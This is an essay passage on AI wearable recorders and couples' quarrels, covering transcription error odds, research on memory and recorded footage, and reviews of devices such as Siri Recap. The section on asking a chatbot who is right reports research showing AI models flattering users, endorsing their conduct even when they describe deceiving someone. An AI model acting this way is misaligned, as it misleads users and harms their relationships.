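People whose partners deny what happened have the strongest case for a recorder, because they can look the event up instead of giving way. But in most quarrels nobody is lying, and how much a recording helps depends on what the two people disagree about. Tom and Anna disagree about three things in their December quarrel. The first is whether Anna offered the Friday outright or only "if work calms down". The second is what she meant, since "I suppose I could" might be a promise or just a kind thought. The third is who was wrong, Anna for working that Friday or Tom for relying on a tentative offer.

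Hardly any experiments have tested the use of recordings in private disputes. Courts have relied on video for much longer, so most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers showed police footage to strangers who had nothing at stake.

### What Anna said

If Tom's recorder had kept the audio from that Sunday, the couple could settle this question in ten seconds by playing it. This is the main argument for using recorders in disputes about wording. But Tom has only a line of text written by software, "Anna will take Friday off", and the couple have to decide how much weight to give it as evidence.

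If they know how often the software makes mistakes, they can answer this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. They multiply the odds they gave Tom's version beforehand by the chance that this line would appear if Tom were right, divided by the chance that it would appear if Anna were right. The error rates below are invented because no maker of these devices is known to publish real ones for a kitchen.

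In a simpler quarrel than theirs, Tom thinks that Anna offered to take the Friday off, Anna thinks that Tom did, and both admit that it could easily be the other way round, so they start at even odds. If the software confuses "I" and "you" in 5 per cent of such lines and makes no other mistake, a line supporting Tom would appear 95 times in 100 if he were right and 5 times in 100 if Anna were. The odds become 19 to 1, so both should now be 95 per cent sure that Tom is right.

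Suppose the software also swaps the two speakers' labels 10 per cent of the time. The line names the right person if the software makes neither mistake or both, since two mistakes cancel out, and the probability of this is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the couple should be 86 per cent sure. If the software swapped labels half the time, the line would be no evidence either way, however accurately the software transcribed the words.

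They disagree about whether Anna's offer came with a condition. Summarising software probably drops conditions much more often than it invents them. Suppose it drops 30 per cent of the conditions people voice and adds one to 2 per cent of unconditional offers. The summary would then show no condition 98 times in 100 if her offer was unconditional, and 30 times in 100 if it was conditional.

| What they dispute | Software's mistakes (invented) | Chance of this line if Tom is right | Chance if Anna is right | How sure both should be of Tom's version |
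|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who offered | Confuses "I" and "you" in 5% of lines | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Who offered | The same, and swaps speaker labels in 10% | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Whether there was a condition | Drops 30% of conditions, invents one in 2% of cases | 98% | 30% | 77% |

If the summary had included "if work calms down", the odds would have been 70 to 2 in Anna's favour with the same software, and both should have been 97 per cent sure she was right. A condition in a summary is strong evidence that someone said it, but a missing condition is only weak evidence that nobody did. A single advertised accuracy figure would not show this difference.

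People who are already arguing are also unlikely to start at even odds. If Tom is 90 per cent sure of his version and Anna gives it a 10 per cent chance, the line should take him to 97 per cent and her to 27. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and still be 70 points apart.

The calculation also assumes that Tom didn't go looking for the line. If he searched fifty summaries and showed Anna the only one that helped him, she should give it less weight. The line doesn't become new evidence when his assistant repeats it fluently, or when Tom, who has read it several times since October, says he remembers it too.

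People may well give way to a record without making any such calculation. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* describes a 2008 experiment in which researchers falsely accused students of cheating on a computer gambling task and showed them a fake video of the cheating. The "vast majority" confessed without resistance. A student accused by a researcher has little reason to resist, and Anna would probably resist more. But she would be defending a two-month-old memory, while the students' memories were only minutes old.

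A false account can mislead people even when they have a genuine recording of the event. In an experiment by Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), volunteers read an officer's report containing false details about an incident caught on a body camera. According to Discover, the report misled them even where the footage didn't support it, and those who identified more with the police relied on the report more. Devices that store a clip next to an AI summary could create a similar problem, since owners may read the summary first and interpret the clip to fit it.

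### Remembering before looking

Police forces have had to decide whether officers may watch their own footage before they write a report. The argument for letting them is that it makes reports more accurate. A policy paper by the Major Cities Chiefs Association (2024), which speaks for American police chiefs, cites a 2015 experiment by Donald Dawes and colleagues. Officers wrote reports on simulated incidents in which they used force, then watched the footage, and could correct minor, moderate and major errors. The chiefs have an interest in the answer, but video almost certainly helps people get more of the visible facts right.

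However, a report made after reviewing a recording may no longer be a separate source. Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe a 2020 study by Adams and colleagues in which people who reviewed footage changed their reports to include only what the camera had shown, dropping things they had experienced themselves. If Anna reads the summary before she tries to remember the conversation, she may likewise leave the sigh out of her account, although it is her best evidence that the offer was reluctant.

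Footage may also affect some kinds of memory more than others. In *Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage* (Hengerer, 2018), people played part of a shooting game that simulated a police encounter, and some then watched a video of their own play. Watching didn't change their memory of events but seemed to change their memory of their state of mind. The result comes from a conference poster that describes the influence as only suggestive, so it needs replicating. If it holds up, it would be a problem for couples who use recordings in arguments, because couples argue about states of mind more than about events.

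The evidence for and against letting officers watch body-camera footage is consistent if the effect depends on whether they write a report first. Annelies Vredeveldt, a legal psychologist at VU Amsterdam, and colleagues found in a field experiment that officers wrote better reports when they used the footage to revise and expand a report they had already written. Kathy Pezdek, a memory researcher who advised the San Francisco police, wants officers to mark whatever they add after viewing. Pezdek (2023) calls it a myth that an officer's memory should perfectly match the video. Recruits interviewed by Deck and colleagues (2025), in *Police recruits’ perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage*, expected footage to give a fuller account than memory alone, but also to make officers' accounts conform to it.

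A couple could copy the procedure for free by each writing down what they remember before either opens the record. It would work less well for Tom and Anna than for the police, because an officer writes within hours or days, while they would be writing in December, and Tom has already read the summary. Anna's page would still be independent evidence.

### What Anna meant

Even if the couple had an audio or video recording and agreed on every word, they could still argue about how serious the offer was. The experiments on video are discouraging on this point, because the way a recording presents an action changes how deliberate the action looks.

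In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse reported four experiments in which 1,610 people watched either real surveillance footage of a murder or a violent tackle in professional football. People who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than people who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. This feeling persisted even when viewers knew exactly how much time had passed, according to Samarrai's *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading* (University of Virginia, 2016). Caruso and colleagues also simulated juries by drawing twelve viewers at a time, and juries that had watched in slow motion were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder. Four more experiments, with 2,737 people, found that showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

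Later work on sports officials is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose more severe penalties after slow-motion replays, especially for hard tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no reliable difference in how intentional elite officials judged fouls to be at different playback speeds. Its conclusion applies only to people with long training in this kind of judgement, which Tom and Anna don't have.

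A transcript of a kitchen conversation may have an effect similar to slow-motion playback. Anna took about three seconds to say her sentence, with her hands in the sink, but Tom can reread it on his screen as often as he likes, and this may make it look like something she had thought about. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by playing some people a recording of an offhand remark, giving others only the text, and asking both groups how firm a commitment it was.

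The camera's position can also affect how viewers judge an event. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared video from an officer's chest with video from a car's dashboard. In the first experiment, 250 people watched real police incidents, including two shootings. Those who saw the body-camera version rated the officer's actions as less intentional than those who saw the dash-camera version (5.10 against 5.61), blamed the officer less and recommended less punishment.

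Turner and colleagues' preferred explanation for viewers' leniency towards the officer is that a body camera hardly shows the person wearing it, and people see less intent in someone they can't see. When the researchers filmed everyday acts, such as kicking over a bin, so that the wearer's arms or feet were in view, the difference disappeared. The score for intent was 6.46 with the limbs visible, 4.97 without them and 6.40 for the view from outside. Two experiments found no support for another explanation, that viewers were lenient because they saw the event through the officer's eyes. *Look there!*, a later study by Jones, Crozier and Strange, the group that tested the false police report, also found that body-camera footage made officers' actions seem less intentional.

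In the last of Turner and colleagues' experiments, 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois judged a real incident. An officer knocked on the window of a car that had stopped in traffic, and the startled driver accelerated and crashed. Everyone read the police report, and two groups also watched a video.

| What people saw | Rated intent | Would indict for battery |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 75.9% |
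| Report and body-camera video | 3.09 | 52.8% |
| Report and dashboard-camera video | 3.63 | 69.1% |

The two camera angles differed in the expected direction, but the report-only group did not fit the pattern. Its members saw the least intent and were still the most willing to indict. The researchers had not predicted this and suspect that readers imagined something worse than the video showed. If so, a recording can calm a dispute by showing people that the event was milder than they had imagined. The result also means that judgements of intent and blame can move in opposite directions, so a couple who agree about what Anna meant may be no closer to agreeing on whether she let Tom down.

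A wearable camera films other people but not its owner. In studies of filmed confessions described by Scientific American, viewers thought a confession more voluntary when the camera had focused on the suspect than when it had focused on the interrogators. Together with Turner and colleagues' results, this suggests that a friend who watched Tom's clip of the washing-up would see Anna as making the decisions and would hardly notice Tom pressing her for an answer. The effect on Tom himself may be smaller, because he was there. Turner and colleagues' videos were all silent, so it is unclear how much camera angle matters when the event is a conversation.

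Even an excellent recording shows little of what a person was thinking. William Ickes, an American psychologist, developed a way to measure how well people can infer each other's thoughts and feelings from a video. He filmed two people talking, then had each of them watch the tape and stop it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling. The other person watched the same tape, paused at the same places, and guessed what it had been. Strangers scored about 20 per cent of the possible points, and married couples, despite years of practice at reading each other, only around 35.

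### Ten couples reread an argument

Couples who quarrel by text message already have a perfect record of what each of them said. In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a system for finding out what else they disagree about. It turns an old text conflict into a short play with two pixel-art figures. The software picks out five to twelve moments and reproduces the messages word for word, locked against editing. A thought bubble above each figure shows an AI-written guess at what that person was feeling, and the couple can rewrite every guess.

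Each partner first corrects the guesses about themselves, then the guesses about the other, and neither sees the other's edits until both have finished. The researchers arrived at this order by trial and error. When pilot participants began with their partner's feelings, one said, "I was writing what I felt, not what he felt". Considering the other side first could also soften people's account of their own anger. As with police reports, people gave a better account of themselves before they had looked at anything else. The couple then watch the play together and go through cards that compare what one person felt with what the other had assumed.

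Ten couples aged 18 to 36 used the system for about an hour on a real conflict more than a week old. Two of the couples discovered misunderstandings without needing to look up the wording. In one couple, the man had written that they should cool down for a bit, meaning a short pause. His girlfriend thought he meant the start of a long silence until she saw his corrected bubble. In the other, the woman found that a conflict she and her boyfriend had considered settled ten days earlier still contained a misunderstanding.

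Participants also filled in questionnaires before and after, on scales from 1 to 7. Median confidence in understanding the partner's perspective rose from 4.17 to 5.33, and concern for the partner rose from 5.83 to 6.33. Their tendency to take the other's perspective rose from 5.00 to 5.75, but that change could be due to chance. Because there was no comparison group, it is unclear whether the play caused any of these changes or whether an hour of calm attention would have done as much. Greater confidence also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which imagining another person's viewpoint made people more confident but not more accurate, whereas asking the other person did improve accuracy. ASIDE involves both imagining and asking. A follow-up should test whether couples read each other better afterwards, which the researchers could have done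 by having them guess each other's perspective on a second old conflict.

People left unchanged 65 per cent of the AI's guesses about themselves and 69 per cent of those about their partner. The guesses may have been accurate, or people who only half remembered an old argument may have accepted plausible sentences about their feelings because they were already there, much as the students in the word-list experiments accepted words that a researcher had added. Several participants said that wrong guesses helped most, because they knew at once what was wrong with them. One thought that the software had made the quarrel sound worse than it was, and another felt that a third party had intruded on something private.

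### Who was wrong

The best evidence on whether a recording can settle blame comes from a police chase in Georgia. In March 2001, officers tried to stop 19-year-old Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He fled. After about six minutes and nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car, which crashed and left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, and the lower courts, which had the video from the police cars, thought a jury should decide. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for Scott by eight votes to one and said it was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself". Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the same tape confirmed the lower courts' view.

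Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video of the chase to about 1,350 Americans and asked for their views. Most agreed with the Court. About three-quarters thought that the danger justified Scott's decision, and 74 per cent thought Harris more to blame than the police. They split much more evenly over whether the chase was worth the risk to the public, with 45 per cent saying it wasn't. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

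| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Black viewers | White viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.85 | 5.14 | 4.42 | 5.03 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public | 3.55 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| The danger justified ending the chase as Scott did | 4.07 | 4.82 | 3.51 | 4.55 |

Democratic and Republican viewers were 0.29 points apart on how dangerous the driving was, but 0.85 apart on whether the chase was worth it and 0.75 apart on whether the ending was justified. People who favour social hierarchy and people who favour equality also differed less over the danger than over the other questions. So did Black and white viewers, although their difference over the danger was still noticeable. Kahan and colleagues think that people see facts in ways that protect their groups' values, and conclude that the Court was wrong to treat any reading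 but its own as unreasonable.

On average, every group in the table agreed that the driving was dangerous. Together, all the characteristics the researchers measured accounted for only about 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so most of the disagreement had other sources. It would therefore overstate the result to say that people see what they want to see. Older viewers thought the driving just as dangerous as younger ones did, although Stevens had suggested that his colleagues were too young to remember overtaking on two-lane roads. The viewers answered alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors, who could have changed their minds.

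Tom and Anna probably share most of their politics, so this division wouldn't trouble them. But each wants to protect their belief that they are a fair and reliable partner, which gives them a bigger stake in their recording than strangers have in a car chase. Nobody has measured how much further apart this pushes a couple who watch their own recording.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

People now often ask a chatbot who is to blame, usually on their own. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 90 young adults in relationships before building their system. Of those who used AI after a conflict, 59 per cent had it analyse what had happened and 56 per cent used it to work out what their partner had been thinking or doing. Trust in what it told them about relationships averaged 5.5 out of 7.

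People may use AI to communicate with a partner who doesn't know about it. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in couples' communication, 26 of them by people on the receiving end. They call this hidden use a covert triad, a relationship between two people in which a third party takes part but only one of the two can see it. They consider a chatbot that corrects spelling a tool, but a third party once it interprets the partner and proposes what to say. They searched for phrases like "boyfriend using AI to text me", so the collection shows that secret use happens but not how common it is.

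A chatbot that one partner consults about a conflict has only that partner's account. In one such case, a woman told Zhang and colleagues in an interview that her partner's AI had "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She feared ending up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other".

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, compared the advice of eleven leading AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the agreeable chatbot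 were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again, which gives companies little reason to change it.

The experiments measured what people intended straight after a conversation, so they can't show whether anyone apologised less in the following weeks. They used models from 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. They also left out the other person's side of the conflict. This omission matters most for recorders, because a machine record might supply that side. A chatbot with a full transcript of the washing-up conversation could point out to Tom that Anna said "if work calms down". If it had only the software's summary, it would get Tom's version from both the summary and Tom.

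No known experiment has tested whether a chatbot flatters people less when it has a record of their dispute, although text conflicts would make this easy to study. Researchers could have some people describe an argument to a chatbot in their own words and others paste in the whole exchange, then ask both partners a week later who had been at fault. If pasting in the exchange brought the partners' answers closer together, that would be the first good evidence that a record reduces the effect of a chatbot's flattery. But the record might instead give the chatbot quotations that make its flattery more convincing.

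Some tools already judge both partners using material supplied by only one of them. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes software to which a user uploads screenshots of an argument. It rates both people on a 13-item questionnaire and assigns each a conflict style, such as "Hostile". The user can adjust both people's scores, and the partner need not know the scores exist. The developers suggest requiring both people's consent in future. Three experts have evaluated the system using a scene from a reality television show, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects real couples.

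### Mediators instead of judges

Researchers who build tools for couples mostly try to avoid giving verdicts. Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, warn that partners who see a chatbot as a referee may start competing over who is right. Their system interrupts aggressive messages in text arguments and suggests gentler wording. In tests with 18 couples, an empathetic version worked best in simulated arguments, but a plainer, more neutral version worked better in real ones because people who were actually upset had less attention to spare. Someone who checks their recordings in the middle of a quarrel would be in the same state, and would find it hard to judge how reliable a summary is.

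In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (Naito, Bickmore and colleagues, 2026), five couples in the Boston area designed their own ideal technology. Many of the ten participants disliked the idea of an AI giving advice and preferred something that would mediate or nudge. Three couples independently designed tools to use during a difficult conversation, none of which tracks who is right. One detects the start of an argument and plays calming music, another is a board game that leads up to hard questions, and the third offers prompts when a text exchange turns sour.

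Many of the same people did like the idea of an objective report on their tone of voice, though one predicted that an AI reading their messages would find her and her partner rude because it wouldn't know how they joke. They were also imagining products they had never used, and someone who rejects a referee in a calm interview may want one during an argument. One man in the ASIDE study said that when he used AI alone, he wanted it to "judge who's right".

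The ASIDE and Boston studies both excluded people with a history of violence in their relationships, for good safety reasons. The findings about mediators therefore don't cover people whose partner hurts them and then denies it. Their dispute may be entirely about what happened, and a shared stage on which both partners rewrite the thought bubbles could harm them. A plain, unsummarised recording that they control would probably serve them better, provided their partner doesn't find it.

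## Reports from people who use AI recorders

Karynn Ikeda and Philipp Comans, married software engineers who live near Sacramento, have recorded their own quarrels. Marketplace's *What it's like to have an AI wearable record everything you say* describes their evenings. Each wore a Limitless Pendant, which they switched on after work, and the company's software summarised their conversations and answered questions about them. The article predates Meta's purchase of Limitless.

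Comans at first refused, asking why he would put his most intimate moments on a server, but agreed because the couple already shared so much online. Much of what the software gave them was mundane, such as a reminder to tidy up before the journalist came and a suggestion to deal with the "shoe situation" by the front door. But both thought the recordings had mostly helped, even those of their fights. Ikeda wanted to see the "deeply unflattering things that you say right in a moment of weakness".

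Ikeda was checking her own words rather than looking up who was right, so her husband didn't have to concede anything for her to learn from them. It is plausible that this could help, since the couples whom Jeffry Simpson and colleagues filmed had changed their accounts of their own behaviour within a week. But the software often mistook Ikeda and Comans for each other, and it handled sarcasm badly. In a quarrel, it could attribute Ikeda's worst remark to Comans or treat a sarcastic "Great, thanks for your help" as gratitude. The couple could at least check the audio, because Limitless kept it, unlike Bee and Apple.

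Their satisfaction is weak evidence about other couples. Both like AI and agreed to the recording, and each had a pendant, so neither depended on the other's archive as Anna depends on Tom's. A journalist looking for users would have missed couples who hated the experience and stopped. Nobody counted the couple's fights or tested their memory, and the same is true of every other account from owners of these devices. These accounts are evidence of what people value and which mistakes they notice.

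Marketplace also interviewed Maclean Dunkin, a 19-year-old engineer at Limitless, who had worn his pendant on a date, with his date's prior knowledge, and asked the AI how he could do better. He reasoned that friends hear only his version of an evening. That is a fair argument for giving a chatbot the record instead of one's own account, but as a Limitless employee he is a poor judge of whether the advice was good.

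### A drink at the hotel bar

Siegler, the columnist who praised Bee, disputed a hotel's charge for a drink he says he never ordered. Bee had summarised his conversation with the bartender, and the summary matched his recollection.

Siegler's case is stronger than Tom's in one way, because the dispute was only days old and he apparently remembered the conversation before he opened the summary, so the two were separate sources. How much the summary added depends on its wording, which he does not quote. A line recording that he had turned down a drink would be good evidence, but a summary that simply didn't mention an order would be much weaker, because summaries leave out so much. Siegler doesn't report whether the hotel gave way, and he concedes that people could probably manipulate such evidence.

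A hotel has a bill, and a guest who disputes it normally has only a memory. A recorder gives the guest evidence to set against the company's paperwork, which reduces the imbalance that Dorri and Zwick worried about. In Tom and Anna's kitchen, neither of them had a record to begin with, so the same device creates an imbalance. Siegler's story is therefore a reasonable argument for wearing a recorder to a hotel, but it hardly bears on wearing one at home. It is also a single anecdote, from a column that called Bee "sort of mind-blowing" soon after Amazon relaunched it.

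### Siri Recap's first month

Siegler was impressed that Bee had worked out the names of his family members, although he had never given it samples of their voices. Apple deliberately designed Siri Recap not to attribute speech to anyone, and it presents this as a protection for people near the wearer. Siri Recap's summaries and Live Rewind's snippets are meant to be short-lived, but the owner can save either, edit the text and export it to another app.

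Both features reached testers in early November, so by early December no outside reviewer had used either for much more than a month. IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) gives the fullest account of using Siri Recap. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes a shorter, more demanding test, in which he had the watch listen all day over the Thanksgiving weekend. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) summarizes Cox's test, and Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, summarizes one by Victoria Song of The Verge.

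| What happened | What the summary contained | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter and her husband had a private conversation about health | A key detail, wrongly | IT Brief |
| A friend described an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical | The reporter as the producer | IT Brief |
| The reporter went to a karaoke party | Music trivia | IT Brief |
| A television show or video game was on | Its dialogue, in the same form as a real conversation | IT Brief |
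| Song watched TikTok videos on her phone | The videos, as part of her life | Tangermann |
| Cox sat typing in a café | The barista's conversations with other customers | Cox |
| Cox's partner had a therapy session | An account that the partner called inaccurate | Bot Mutiny |

Several of these mistakes probably have the same cause. According to Tangermann, Song says Apple has not trained the feature on the owner's voice, so the software has trouble detecting when the owner is taking part. Apple seemed to avoid attributing one person's words to another by leaving out speaker labels. But the musical shows that the mistake can return in the summary. A summary still has to be about somebody, and the model may write it as if that person were the wearer.

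Cox thought the café summaries contradicted Apple's documentation, which says the software gives priority to conversations the wearer is in. But giving those conversations priority doesn't exclude others. Apple says the feature looks for the most audible conversation in the room, and because Cox was sitting silently, that may well have been the barista's chat. When Cox asked about this, the company repeated its published description and gave its example of a lecture in a quiet room. A rule that picks up a lecture will also pick up strangers' conversations, such as one about holiday plans.

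The summary included details that Cox had not consciously heard, such as the city where the family of a stranger's girlfriend lives, so no cue could have helped him recall them. He learned them from the summary, but a year later he might easily believe that he had overheard them. The name of the city hardly matters, but the watch also picked up part of a phone call that Cox's partner took in another room. If Tom's recorder did that with Anna's calls to her sister, he could learn things she had never told him, and they could quarrel about that too.

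According to Bot Mutiny, the watch's software sends Apple's servers the condensed conversation along with context that includes the wearer's calendar events and city. This context should help a model interpret a scrap of talk, but it might also let plans from the calendar affect the record. If Tom's calendar said "Friday off with Anna", a model might be more likely to interpret an ambiguous exchange as an agreement. Nobody seems to have tested this, although anyone with the watch could, by recording the same conversation with different calendar entries.

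Siri Recap also helped the IT Brief reporter recover a detail from a chat with a colleague that might otherwise have been left out of an article, and reminded the reporter to text a friend about a musician. A colleague who had missed a meeting thought the summary gave a good idea of it. But more often the summaries were too vague to use. One bullet point read, in full, "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limit how useful the feature is.

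A vague summary has an advantage for a couple in a dispute. "Discussed taking Friday off" doesn't show whether Anna attached a condition, but it also won't convince Tom that she didn't. Summaries that are specific and wrong are the worst kind, and the health detail shows that Siri Recap sometimes produces those too.

These reviews show that such errors occur, but not how often, because reviewers report the mistakes they happen to recognise and that make a good story. A plausible mistake about a dull conversation gets past them. Only the therapy summary was checked by someone other than the wearer. The software was also a test version, which Apple may improve before most people can use it.

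### Glasses that explain the day

Apple strips out the tone of a conversation, while a rival product, the MemoMind One, adds one. These $399 glasses from the Chinese projector maker Xgimi have microphones and a display but no camera. For a further $20 a month, they turn a day's talk into "Moments" that the wearer can search. In *You Don't Want Smart Glasses That Record Everything You Say*, Pero (2026) reports that his Moments described his working day and commented on his state of mind. After a tiring day, he read that it "wasn't just about testing a device; it was about testing your own limits".

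Pero found this creepy, and no recording could support such a claim about his past. He knew that evening whether it was true, but someone reading it two years later would have a fluent account of how they had felt and little to compare it with. In the video-game experiment that Hengerer reported, reviewing a recording seemed to alter people's memory of their state of mind more than their memory of events. A nightly commentary on one's mood would have a stronger effect of the same kind, but that is only a guess, since one review of one product can show what the software writes but not what its owners come to believe.

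### What people expect of the Looki L1

Few people own these devices yet, and far more have an opinion about them than have worn one. Ma and colleagues collected online comments about the Looki L1 camera between August and December 2025, its first months on sale. They took 2,711 comments in English and 2,342 in Chinese from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. They used software to sort each language's comments into topics, then read samples from each topic to identify themes.

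Commenters in both languages compared the camera to *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong, and to *1984*. Some had given up on privacy ("they already have everything"), and others wondered whether filming strangers was legal. Many also thought the camera could help in caring for people with dementia, the use for which the evidence from wearable cameras is most encouraging.

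The comments closest to Tom and Anna's quarrel were in English. Some commenters welcomed the camera as a defence against gaslighting, the practice of making someone doubt their own memory by denying what happened. One wrote "Bad news for gaslighters", and another looked forward to "the amount of arguments I could win". They imagined using the device to disprove partners, friends and colleagues who deny their own words.

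Research by Scoboria's group found that there are people in that position, and a record could help them. But the commenters assume that the person wearing the device is the one in the right. Someone who habitually denies things can buy a Looki too, and can choose which clips to bring up. The hope also depends on the dispute being about what happened. The commenter who expects to win arguments may find that other people watch the same clip and disagree about its meaning, as many viewers of the Georgia police chase did.

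Commenters in Chinese wrote more about institutions than those in English. Some called the technology "a gift to capitalists" and expected employers to use it to get more work out of tired workers. Others predicted permanent records on every citizen and a stricter social credit system. Many thought its spread was inevitable. The closest concerns in English were fear of hackers and distrust of large technology companies.

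Ma and colleagues explain the contrast partly by cultural differences in how people think and how they regard authority. Their data can't separate this from simpler causes, because the two sets of comments came from different platforms, where different users were replying to different videos. The researchers also give no count for each theme, so the size of the contrast is unknown. They removed the company's own accounts but not the influencers whose reviews drew many of the comments, and some influencers may have had reasons to be positive. Most of the comments are about imagined use of a single product, so the study is good evidence of which hopes and fears came to people's minds but no evidence of what happens when they wear the camera.

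### How often people look back

Whether a recorder improves its owner's memory or distorts it depends heavily on how often the owner opens the record, and no known survey has measured this. There is little more evidence from earlier lifeloggers. Gordon Bell gave up the practice and told Computerworld in 2016 that it had not been bringing much value to his life. Researchers showed 50 randomly chosen events to CG, who wore a SenseCam for two and a half years, so his case does not show how many he would have looked up himself.

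In a 2014 study, Roberto Hoyle and colleagues had 36 people wear a camera for a week and asked how they managed their privacy. Some preferred to control what the camera captured as they wore it, partly to avoid going through all the pictures afterwards. This suggests that reviewing recordings feels like a chore, and if one week is a burden, few people will browse through years. But these were recruits with an unfamiliar camera, and people who take up lifelogging by choice may be more patient.

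AI recorders may change how often people review their records, because summaries now arrive unasked. A summary of Cox's chat with the barista appeared on his watch and phone about ten minutes later. Someone who would never open an archive may still read a line on their watch. Lifeloggers who did look back saw pictures, which could remind them of what the camera had missed, whereas owners of AI recorders mostly see sentences written by a model. The typical owner might therefore review far more of their life than Bell did, but in a form less likely to help them remember it. The companies could use their logs to see how owners use the summaries, by counting how many they read on the day, how many they return to after a month, and how often they open the transcript behind one.

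### Talking near a recorder

Allie Miller, who advises large companies on AI, told Marketplace that she now looks at people's wrists, necks and ears when she talks to them. Another speaker at an AI conference had secretly recorded a conversation Miller thought was private, though not with a wearable. She has become less trusting and more careful about what she says. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told IT Brief that interactions will change if everyone worries about "somebody wearing a wire".

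Mayer-Schönberger predicted this in *Delete*, but one consultant's reaction and one ethicist's forecast do not confirm it. Miller works among the people most likely to own such devices, and someone had just betrayed her confidence. Hoyle's lifeloggers worried about the people around them but reported almost no objections from them. In another 2014 study, Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés about a stranger nearby who was wearing augmented-reality glasses. Most were indifferent or unhappy about it, and some wanted wearers to ask first. Ma and colleagues, summarising early field research on Google Glass, attributed much of bystanders' discomfort to not knowing whether the device was recording.

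Current devices do little to remove that uncertainty. Many have a small light, but Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything*, points out that people may not notice it or know what it means. The MemoMind glasses have no such light. Siri Recap gives no signal to people nearby, and Live Rewind's chime, which sounds only when the wearer asks for the text, was sometimes inaudible in Cox's tests. The IT Brief reporter asks for consent before using a device like Bee but struggled to explain a watch that makes neither a recording nor a transcript. The watch stays on until its owner turns it off, so it picked up some private conversations by accident.

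Cox reports that some people in the San Francisco area now assume that someone is recording them all the time. If that assumption spread, it could change the conversations that couples later argue about, and people might well become both clearer and less generous. People say things like "I suppose I could take the Friday off" when they don't expect to be held to them. If Anna knew that a microphone was on, she might say firmly that she would see how work went, which would prevent the quarrel, or she might say nothing, and Tom would lose the offer.

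This is hard to test because researchers who study conversation usually record it, and the participants know. To compare conversations with and without a recorder, they would need another way to learn what people said when nothing was recording. Researchers could have pairs of friends talk with or without a wearable in view, then ask each friend separately how many things they had decided not to mention. The answers would depend on memory and candour, but this would be true of both groups.

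### When recording is lawful

In the United States, whether it is legal to record a conversation depends mainly on how many of the people talking have to agree. Under federal law and in most states, one person's agreement is enough, and that person can be the one recording, so the speaker who secretly recorded Miller probably did nothing illegal. About a dozen states require everyone's agreement for at least some conversations. Washington is one, as Glenn Fleishman notes in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026). Germany makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission.

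One-party consent allows a recording only if the person making it is in the conversation or someone in the conversation has agreed to it. In most states, Tom could lawfully record his own talk with Anna, but he could not rely on this rule to record her phone call in the next room, and Cox could not rely on it for the therapy session. The law is less clear for the café, because federal law protects spoken conversations only where people can reasonably expect privacy, and a chat across a counter may not qualify.

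Companies stress that they keep no audio, but some bloggers doubt that this settles the legal question. In a reaction collected by Tsai (2026) in *Audio Intelligence*, one writer asks whether transcribing a conversation is itself a way of saving it, and objects that the watch's owner, not Apple, might have to defend it in court. The doubt has some basis in the federal wiretap statute, which prohibits intentionally acquiring the contents of a private conversation with a device, even if no one keeps a recording. An owner who forgot that the watch was listening could argue that the acquisition was not intentional. No known court has yet decided how wiretap law applies to a summary made from audio that the device then deleted.

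Washington's statute is a poor fit for devices that delete their audio. It treats consent as given if someone announces to everyone present that they are about to record, but the announcement must also be in the recording, and these devices keep no proof of it. Apple tells owners to be considerate and, according to Bot Mutiny, to follow the relevant laws, so a watch owner who travels between states has to work out what those laws are.

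The strict rules protect Anna, but they can work against people whose partners hurt them and deny it afterwards. Washington allows one person to record a conversation without the other's consent if it conveys a threat of bodily harm. That exception probably doesn't cover a conversation the next morning in which the partner denies having made the threat.

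## How an assistant should present the past

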